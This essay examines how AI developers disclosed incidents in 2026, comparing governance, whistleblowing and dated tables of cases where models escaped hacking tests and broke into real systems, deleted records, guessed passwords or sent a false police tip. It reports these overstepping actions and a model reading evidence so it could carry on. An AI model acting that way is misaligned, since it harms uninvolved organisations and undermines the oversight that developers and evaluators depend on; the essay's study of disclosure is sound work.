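Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale. The seven co-founders jointly control one share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

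Public shareholders therefore could not outvote the founders to make Anthropic explain an incident. The same structure could help candour if investors wanted a harm kept quiet, since the founders could ignore them. The trust could press for disclosure through the directors it elects, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he doubts that it is really a safety body.

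When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Formally, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's, because no group of founders holds a majority of votes. But the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors at the time, and Tech Brew reports that allies of the chief executive, Sam Altman, fill the board that could fire him.

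An earlier board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he was not consistently candid with it, but he returned within days. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that an independent investigation had found no conduct that required his removal. That finding may well be correct, but outsiders cannot check it because the investigation produced no written report.

Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the trust or the foundation. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through special shares. A report from the lab also has to get past its own managers and Google's before it reaches a board.

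These voting rights don't show whether an engineer's worry reaches senior leaders. Staff at AI companies do look much less timid than staff at the BBC or Bristol. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand people at leading AI companies, including 394 OpenAI employees, signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for a slowdown. But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is safer than reporting that your own manager ignored a warning.

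### Lawsuits and share offerings

All three developers have a lot to lose in court. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. A month later, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied.

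Share offerings add to what developers could lose from an incident. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, and it filed the public version on 26 October. In June, Axios expected OpenAI's filing to be public by the time Anthropic set its share price. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion. At that value, an incident that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders about $10 billion, far more than most fines.

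A prospectus can also force a company to be more open. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that Anthropic used to lose little by discussing existential risk, because its warnings set it apart from competitors, but that statements about risk in a prospectus carry legal liability. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a material fact. But "material" means important to investors, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion. If one of its models broke into a small charity's server and wiped the records, the charity might close, but Anthropic's investors would barely notice. Securities law therefore gives a developer stronger reasons to disclose harms to itself than harms to other people.

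Governments can also punish an admission. SAN reported that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic while the company was preparing to go public. A developer in such a dispute may fear that hostile officials will use even a minor disclosed incident against it.

Google showed this kind of fear before today's chatbots existed. In March 2018 it found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that could have exposed data from up to 500,000 accounts. The public learned of it in October, when the Wall Street Journal reported the flaw and an internal memo in which staff warned that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest". Google replied that it had found no evidence of misuse and that the flaw had not met its threshold for telling users. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit. Google+ had no protective mission, so the case is another reason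 to doubt that a safety brand is what makes a technology company secretive.

### Leaving and speaking out

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then told most former employees that it would not hold them to the promise.

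Anthropic had used a milder version. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some severance agreements had barred criticism, and wrote that the company would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. That October, Anthropic put a similar promise in its scaling policy and gave staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Both companies changed course after outsiders raised the matter publicly.

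OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whole whistleblowing policy. The other six may have had good policies, but outsiders could not tell. Even a good policy can't remove employees' fear of becoming known as troublemakers.

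Safety researchers have been resigning publicly for years. Jan Leike, who led work on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and publicly complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, 2024). In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One of them, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, posted a two-page resignation letter with footnotes (Tech Brew, *One exit after another*, 2026).

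Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 got far more attention. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had employed him, were "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have owned any of his shares there. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Anthropic's public answer came mainly from Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. It is hard to imagine a bishop or hospital director writing anything like this about his own institution while still employed there.

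David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in the Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International (2026), in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). A week after the essay, Robinson told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

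These departures are good evidence that fear doesn't silence everyone. They are weaker evidence about concealment, because Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson all drew attention to general dangers, and none of them is known to have revealed a particular harm that their employer was hiding. There may have been none to reveal. But an employee who reveals that a named manager withheld an incident report is breaking a confidence, which is different from repeating the company founders' own warnings about extinction.

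The dispute over three other OpenAI researchers is closer to that kind of case. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, while it examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, without giving him details or anything in writing. Balesni gave a similar account. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, and that she had reported the mistake within minutes and had earlier asked to have the access removed.

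OpenAI, however, said its investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI later told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond the work with METR. One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

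Nobody outside the company has the evidence to decide who is right. A company that holds dangerous technology and trade secrets does need rules about who can share what. But the effect on colleagues depends on what they believe happened. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that employees can't tell what is allowed if conduct that was normal last month is grounds for dismissal this month. They asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. If OpenAI writes these rules, the remaining staff will at least have something to cite.

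### Who can read the logs

When an AI agent misbehaves, the fullest record of what it did is usually a transcript on the developer's computers. The developer decides how long to keep it, who searches it and what to publish. The developer also carries out the first investigation, because nobody else can.

Two kinds of incident partly escape this control. People who talk to a chatbot have their own copy of the conversation, and the parents who sued OpenAI in August 2025 had found their son's conversations on his phone. An agent that breaks into another company's systems leaves traces there, although the victim may not know the intruder was an AI model. A near miss inside a developer's own test environment leaves no trace outside it.

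Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report of 7 April on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, says the company removed text from the public version because the text might help people misuse AI or might reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic's technical employees can read the redacted text, as can a team whose job is to challenge such reports, and the company promised to show it to some outside reviewers. Anthropic asks all the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

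Hundreds of people could notice if Anthropic had cut a passage because it was embarrassing, whereas only the bishop has the key to a diocese's secret archive. But the company chooses the outside reviewers and weighs the public benefit itself, and it hasn't promised to restore a passage if the reviewers object. Commercial sensitivity is also a broad enough reason to cover embarrassing material. An account of how a monitoring system failed, for example, might well help a rival, and it would also embarrass the company.

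The reviewers have publicly disagreed with the company. In an earlier exercise, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* alongside reviews by an internal team and METR, both of which had been given evidence that was not in the published report. Both teams agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning, and Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism. Publishing outside reviewers' doubts next to its own conclusions would have been unusual for a hospital in any of the inquiries.

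In the April report, Anthropic also disclosed its own errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Three days after publication, it corrected a passage about a test of its monitoring system to say that the test had covered only one key component. British ministers took years to correct their account of hepatitis C screening, although they had much more at stake.

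OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. NPR reports that the two organisations called their investigation "brief". On 12 September 2026 Altman promised to follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access. Korbak and colleagues describe this as a commitment to give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. That would be a big change, because reviewers who can search the logs might find incidents that nobody had thought to show them. A month later the three former employees feared that OpenAI would back out, but OpenAI denied that it would.

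Developers publish a great deal of research, which gives outsiders some idea of what to look for, but they publish selectively. According to Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about risk at OpenAI and said its communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months and had become more reluctant to publish results that made its own models look bad. Google DeepMind also appears to give outside organisations a smaller role in checking its account of its own incidents, though a lack of published reviews is weak evidence of what happens in private.

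### What hospitals and churches didn't have

In the sports and church cases, the person who did the harm was a colleague, often an admired one. Staff at USA Gymnastics, for example, had known Larry Nassar for years. When an AI model breaks into a server, staff have no such friendship to protect, and the model can't block their promotions or plead with their superiors for leniency. Disbelief should also be rarer, since engineers expect software to go wrong.

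That advantage disappears when the question is what people did. Someone chose the model's permissions, someone else switched off an alarm that kept sounding, and a manager wanted the test finished by Friday. Unlike the model, these people have friends and careers. An institution can describe the model's behaviour in detail while saying very little about them.

The victims also differ, since many are companies with security staff, lawyers and press contacts, and their complaints carry more weight than those of a child in a choir or a 15-year-old gymnast. They don't depend on the developer, whereas a gymnast who complains could lose a place on the team. But because they had no relationship with the developer, they may never think to ask it about the harm. A lonely teenager who comes to harm after talking to a chatbot, however, may be taken no more seriously than the victims in the earlier cases.

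Unlike a diocese, an AI developer has rivals that would gain from exposing an incident. Staff also move between companies and take their expectations with them. Coxon had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, and Balesni had helped found an independent testing organisation. A researcher with other job offers is in a stronger position than the junior surgeon in Muehlheusser and Roider's model. Unvested shares weaken that position, as does a community so small that people at the next company are old friends of people at the last.

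Press attention may be the largest difference. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, whereas Stephen Bolsin spent years trying to get anyone to look at Bristol's death rates. This much attention should raise the chance that a harm is exposed if several people know about it. It makes less difference to a harm recorded only in a log that nobody has read.

### Five predictions

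These predictions are inferences from the earlier cases and from the conditions at AI developers. None is a finding that a developer has concealed anything.

Developers will disclose their models' misbehaviour more readily than their own people's lapses. A misbehaving model fits their warnings about AI, while a missed alarm or a late phone call damages their claim to be careful. To test this, someone could record, for each incident, when the public learned of the model's behaviour, when it learned of the human lapse behind it, and who revealed each. If developers usually reveal both at the same time, without prompting, the prediction is wrong. Anthropic's admission of errors in April 2026 counts slightly against the prediction, although the company described those errors as posing no significant safety risk.

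The prediction is that in at least a third of incidents that reach other people's systems, a victim, journalist or security researcher will notice something wrong before the developer announces the incident. A clearly lower share would count against this, unless developers were missing incidents that outsiders had also missed.

Most of the delay will come before anyone at the developer recognises the incident. Models produce far more transcripts than people can read, and the hospital studies suggest that organisations lose most information at the lowest level, where nobody classes an event as a harm. The detection lag should usually be longer than the notification lag. The prediction fails if developers typically find incidents within days and then take weeks to tell the victims. The result could easily be misleading because the developer supplies the date of recognition.

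The safety-branded developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, should publish more incidents than Meta or xAI, because they look harder for them and have more reason to talk about risk. But their victims should wait about as long to be notified, because the same kinds of lawyers and managers get involved at any company once someone inside has recognised a harm. If Anthropic and OpenAI consistently notified victims sooner than Meta and xAI after recognising similar harms, that would be evidence that their mission makes them more open. If Meta and xAI publish too few dates to compare, the prediction about timing can't be tested.

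Share offerings will make disclosures more general. After a developer goes public, its reports should contain more warnings about what could go wrong and fewer details about who or what failed in a particular case. One could test this by comparing the incident reports Anthropic published before June 2026 with those from the year after its shares start trading, and measuring what proportion identify a specific failure in the company's own controls. If the proportion stays the same or rises, either investors' lawyers have less influence than expected or the company fears omitting a material fact more than admitting one.

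## How have AI developers disclosed incidents so far?

Between 21 July and 9 October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their AI models had acted without permission on other people's computer systems. Most of the evidence for testing the five predictions comes from this period, because the companies, their victims and the press gave dates for much of what happened.

Dates below are in 2026 unless the table gives another year. A dash means the accounts discussed in this section don't give a date, and a question mark means the date is doubtful. Irregular is a start-up that tests models' hacking skills for several developers.

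| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in OpenAI's staff messaging system | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | — | July 2024 |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's three cases at Irregular | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case at Irregular | January | August or early September | — | 9 September |
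| OpenAI at Irregular | May? | Late July | — | 4 August |
| Meta at Irregular | May? | Late July | — | 5 August |
| Google at Irregular | May | Late July | — | 18 September |
| Claude at the UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 28 July (the institute) | — | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |

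The lags follow from these dates. They are ranges where a date is only approximate.

| Incident | Detection lag | Notification lag | Publication lag | Who found it | What led to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker at OpenAI | — | — | About 15 months | — | Press report |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 0 days | 1 day | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Victim's own announcement |
| Anthropic's three cases | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days | Anthropic | Search after OpenAI's announcement |
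| Anthropic's fourth case | 6–8 months | — | Up to 39 days | Anthropic | Preparation for an outside review |
| OpenAI at Irregular | 2–3 months? | — | 4–8 days | Outside tester | — |
| Meta at Irregular | 2–3 months? | — | 5–9 days | Irregular | — |
| Google at Irregular | 2–3 months | — | 49–53 days | Irregular | Journalists' questions |
| UK AI Security Institute | 0–3 days | — | 7 days | The institute | The institute's own report |
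| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days | OpenAI | Prime minister's announcement |
| False police tip | 65–74 days | 7–16 days | 9–18 days | Anthropic | Anthropic's own report |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July several OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed, and on 16 July it announced that AI agents had attacked it, though it didn't know whose they were. Willison recounts what happened next in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about the attack, unaware that its own models were responsible. On 19 July OpenAI discovered an attack on one of its internal systems and began cancelling exposed credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some more, learned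 that Hugging Face already had, and realised that the two attacks were the same. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, counts the ten days from the intrusion on 11 July. By Willison's dates, nearly all of that time passed before OpenAI understood what its models had done, and it told Hugging Face almost immediately afterwards.

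OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the attack is weaker evidence of openness than it seems. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had strong reason to look for whoever was responsible, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret.

It is also debatable when OpenAI recognised the harm. Axios published *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) on 26 August, the day OpenAI released its technical report. Warning signs are a reason to look for harm, even if they don't show that anyone had recognised it. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's review to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covered much of what the models did, but left out the earlier weeks in which staff might have acted on the warning signs and the days after 16 July when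 nobody at OpenAI connected Hugging Face's announcement with OpenAI's own test.

OpenAI described its side of the incident in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which includes plans to monitor its systems more closely and centralise its incident response. By the end of July, OpenAI had found more affected organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

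### Anthropic's search and its corrections

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems after the test instructions told them they had no internet access. Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the organisations on 27 July, then published on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

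The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic took about three months to detect it and then three days to start telling people. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked for internet access before the tests, watched the logs in real time and read more of the transcripts afterwards.

The July account understated some of what had happened. Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in a longer assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. The first search had relied on AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR.

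Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said that people had set up the test badly and that the models had arguably been reasonable to think everything around them was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on. It regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had written.

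The reported extent of one of the harms also grew. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials from a company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company may have heard about the deletion earlier, but the public did not learn of it until 41 days after the first announcement.

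Anthropic corrected its July errors within weeks, so they look like honest mistakes made in a hurry. It also had a practical reason to be thorough, because METR was about to read the same transcripts. The fourth incident raises a smaller doubt, because *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's long post of 31 August about the lessons from July, mentions only three incidents at Irregular. Anthropic may not yet have confirmed the fourth, or it may have been waiting to report it in the September assessment.

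### Four developers, one evaluator

Irregular's tests provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because each developer had to decide what to do with much the same news. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all used Irregular as an evaluator. Its tests had an internet connection that the models weren't supposed to have, and models from all four developers got into real systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches were part of one issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July.

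The date of that warning matters for judging Google, and it was probably late July. Irregular itself gave that date, as does The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection before Anthropic's review. Since Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, Irregular probably warned the others between then and the end of the month. However, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google in May, which would mean Google kept quiet for at least 110 days.

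By that count, OpenAI took four to eight days to tell the public. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that Irregular and another outside tester had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a fictional target had the same name as a real website, which its model then attacked. Similar mix-ups over names led to one of Anthropic's incidents and to Google's.

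Meta took five to nine days to disclose its incident, but it said much less. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta's 5 August statement to the media, in which Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Meta was still investigating. The model's name and the claim that it had altered the victim's internal systems came from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. It isn't clear whether Meta had planned to announce the incident or was answering reporters who already had the story.

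OpenAI's and Meta's quick disclosures weren't independent of Anthropic's. Once Anthropic had named Irregular on 30 July, any journalist covering the story could ask who else had used it. That sharply raised the chance that OpenAI and Meta would be exposed, which made silence riskier. They might have published anyway, but we can't tell from this comparison.

Google did not confirm three break-ins by its Gemini model until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Gemini guessed passwords until it got in in one case, and found credentials in a public repository in the other two, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. She also said Google had made sure the three companies knew, according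 to *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Google had not told the public because it didn't regard the episode as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. It called the break-ins a case of "mistaken identity", and Adkins said "the model acted appropriately", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that Google also compared Gemini to ethical hackers who find flaws in companies' systems and report them privately.

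This defence has some merit. The three companies had the strongest claim to know, and Google says they were told. Ethical hackers don't usually announce whose systems they have entered, either. But they normally work under rules set by the owner, and these companies had not authorised Gemini to guess their passwords.

Google's reason also depends on how it classified the incident, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this classification is unreliable. Anthropic first put its own incidents in much the same category but still published them. One of its models had stopped when it realised its target was real, as Gemini did. When Anthropic later reran that model from different points in the incident, it kept attacking most of the time. One good decision is weak evidence that a model will behave well next time, and outsiders can't check Google's interpretation of Gemini's conduct if they don't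 know the incident happened. Google's classification resembles the way hospital staff recorded a harm as a known complication.

Severity may explain some of the difference. Claude deleted a company's records and Meta's model reportedly altered its victim's systems, while nothing suggests that Gemini did any damage. A developer that publishes only serious incidents would have treated these cases differently even if it didn't want to hide anything. But Anthropic published its milder cases along with the worst one. Kai Chen, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, told the Wall Street Journal that a finding needn't have caused harm or revealed a wider pattern to be worth sharing.

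Leaving out Google's cases also distorted the public account. In August, The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) argued that the real issue was a single point of failure in testing, and Google's cases would have strengthened that argument. Constantin distinguishes a story about four developers losing control of four models, which would concern capability, from one about managing the supplier of a badly configured test.

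By the end of July, Irregular knew about incidents involving all four developers. When reporters asked about Meta in early August, Irregular said there were "no current open issues". This was probably true of the technical fault, but the public still hadn't heard about Google. Testing companies usually owe their clients confidentiality, so the public may be no more likely to hear about an incident when a third-party evaluator knows about it.

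The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, responded differently when Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a hacking test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. According to the blog onyxdigital, the institute's monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, staff stopped the tests within an hour, and the institute published a report on 4 August. The institute had no commercial relationship with Anthropic to protect, but its live monitoring probably explains the quick detection better than its government status does.

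### The Medicare portal and the police tip

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent accessed some non-public data, but the government believes this included no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament.

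The break-in took place on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. Government staff then worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

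OpenAI was responsible for the delay before the email, and the Australian government for at least some of the two-week delay after it. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" and had sent the notice in an unacceptable way. He had a point about the address, because a tip line is a reasonable place for a stranger to report a flaw, but not for a company to report that its own agent has broken into a government system.

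OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it worked out what had happened, but took at least 29 days to tell Australia. Hugging Face had already noticed the attack, whereas Australian agencies had detected nothing. This would fit a company that discloses sooner when exposure is likely, but differences between the cases could also explain the timing. Hugging Face was an emergency, with stolen credentials to cancel, while the Medicare case was one old finding in a very large review. Two cases are too few to settle the question. Anthropic began telling its victims within three days, although they hadn't noticed anything either.

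In the week before Albanese spoke, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. By then, both OpenAI and Services Australia knew about the Medicare incident, but the public didn't.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic discovered it in late September, told the police on 7 October and published an account on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". It lasted 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for at least the first 65. Anthropic also disclosed another case of a model acting on a real government website, this one involving visa forms.

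### Lapses by people, and a warning about a user

In each of those cases, a model did something it shouldn't have. Companies can also fail in ways that don't involve a model, which leaves them no surprising machine behaviour to describe.

The oldest example in the table is of this kind. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from staff discussions about the company's technology. Executives told employees and the board that April but decided against a public announcement because the hacker had not stolen customer or partner information. They didn't inform the FBI because they believed he was a private individual without links to a foreign government. They may have judged the risk fairly but, as with Google's reason, nobody outside the company could examine their reasoning until a newspaper reported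 the breach.

Bloomberg, rather than Anthropic, broke the news in April 2026 that a small group of outsiders had been using the restricted model Claude Mythos since the day its limited release began, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic responded that it was investigating. If Anthropic didn't know about the access before Bloomberg called, it failed to detect the incident but didn't conceal it.

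By contrast, Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that contractors' chats with its models had run without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The company had failed to apply a safeguard it tells the public to rely on, so the admission did not support its message that models are dangerous and Anthropic is careful.

Harm involving a user is harder to classify in the table. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later became the suspect in a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that the account's descriptions of gun violence had alarmed OpenAI staff, and that some had wanted to call the police. Leaders decided that the account didn't meet the company's threshold for doing so, a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. OpenAI contacted the Canadian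 police after the shooting.

No harm had happened when OpenAI decided not to alert the police, so the eight months between the ban and the shooting aren't a notification lag in the usual sense. A company with hundreds of millions of users also can't report every violent fantasy to the police, since nearly all of them come from people who were never going to hurt anyone. But the case resembles the hospital inquiries in how the information was handled. Employees recognised a danger and raised it with the people above them, who applied a rule that let them do nothing. Police in British Columbia might have known more about the suspect than OpenAI did, but they never had the chance to combine what they knew with what OpenAI knew. The public later learned of the company's internal debate from a newspaper.

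### How the predictions have fared

At Irregular, developers were often readier to disclose human error than their models' misbehaviour, contrary to the prediction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all revealed the misconfigured test at the same time as the break-in, because the misconfiguration excused the model. The embarrassing news about Anthropic's model came later, when the company withdrew that excuse. The prediction assumed that developers would find it easier to blame a model than a person, but a company that sells models has reasons to prefer a human error, particularly if it can share the blame with a supplier.

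Anthropic's post of 31 August is even stronger evidence against the prediction, because in it Anthropic volunteered information that few companies would. It said that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed alarms about flawed training tasks as false positives. It also said that it had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach them to hide their thinking. The prediction therefore looks wrong for Anthropic, but it looks partly right for OpenAI. On 21 July the public learned what OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face, but it didn't hear about the earlier warning signs until 36 days later. Press reports also revealed the 2023 hack and the debate over the Tumbler Ridge account.

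The prediction that outsiders would notice at least a third of the incidents before the developer announced them holds under some ways of counting but not others. Nine of the disclosures in the table involve a model reaching somebody else's system. Outsiders noticed first in two of them (22%), those involving Hugging Face and Google. Splitting Anthropic's and Google's groups into separate incidents gives four out of 13 (31%). The share rises to six out of 13 (46%) if one includes the police website's spam marking and the automatic removal of a malicious package that Claude had uploaded to PyPI, a public library of software. In both cases the material was flagged as bad outside the developer, but nobody there knew that an AI model had sent it. The evidence so far doesn't settle the prediction, which needed a tighter definition of noticing.

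The best-supported prediction so far is that most of the delay would come before the incident was recognized. Four incidents have dates for both lags, and in all four the detection lag was longer than the notification lag: 9 days versus 0 for Hugging Face, at least 85 versus 3 for Anthropic's earliest case at Irregular, up to 54 versus at least 29 for Medicare, and at least 65 versus at most 16 for the police tip. The Medicare result is the least certain because OpenAI had recorded the breach "by" 12 August, and if anyone there had understood it before about 30 July, the notification lag would have been longer. The developers also chose which dates to give, but only large errors would reverse the other three results.

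As predicted, Anthropic and OpenAI published more incidents than Meta, and xAI doesn't appear in the table. Meta and xAI didn't necessarily have fewer incidents, since Anthropic and OpenAI have described very large searches of their old records. The other half of the prediction, that victims would wait about equally long to be notified whichever developer was responsible, remains untested because the victim in Meta's incident has no known notification date.

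Publication speed offers a rough substitute. Among the developers that used Irregular, Meta published about as fast as Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, whose AI lab appeals to safety more than Meta does, was much slower. A safety brand therefore did little to predict how quickly the public heard, but it may have influenced how much the public heard, since Anthropic released a long report and promised a transcript while Meta issued a short statement. The contrast between Google and Anthropic could also reflect many other differences, such as Google's much larger size and its greater stakes outside AI.

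It is too soon to judge whether share offerings will make disclosures vaguer, because judging this requires a year of reports published after trading starts. The incident reports Anthropic published in the months after submitting its draft prospectus describe specific failures in its own monitoring and testing, so even if lawyers were already toning down the reports, considerable detail remained.

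### Incidents nobody has disclosed

The known cases suggest that victims often fail to notice incidents. The two organisations Anthropic reached in July hadn't detected anything, and the inquiry Albanese announced would look into why Australian security agencies had missed the Medicare breach. When the victim notices nothing, the public usually depends on the developer to search its records and disclose what it finds.

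Anthropic's repeated searches give some idea of how many incidents a search can miss. The July search found three. The wider search in August and September covered about 481 million transcripts, from which an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found the same three incidents and the one from January. Ecologists estimate an animal population from two searches by multiplying the two totals and dividing by the number of animals found in both. Here that gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean that the two searches together missed no incidents.

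The formula works only if the two searches are independent. These weren't, because the same company designed both, both relied on AI to do the reading, and the people involved had the same idea of what they were looking for. If searches like these could recognise only 60% of such incidents (an invented figure), four known cases would imply about seven in total, and repeating the search wouldn't find the other three.

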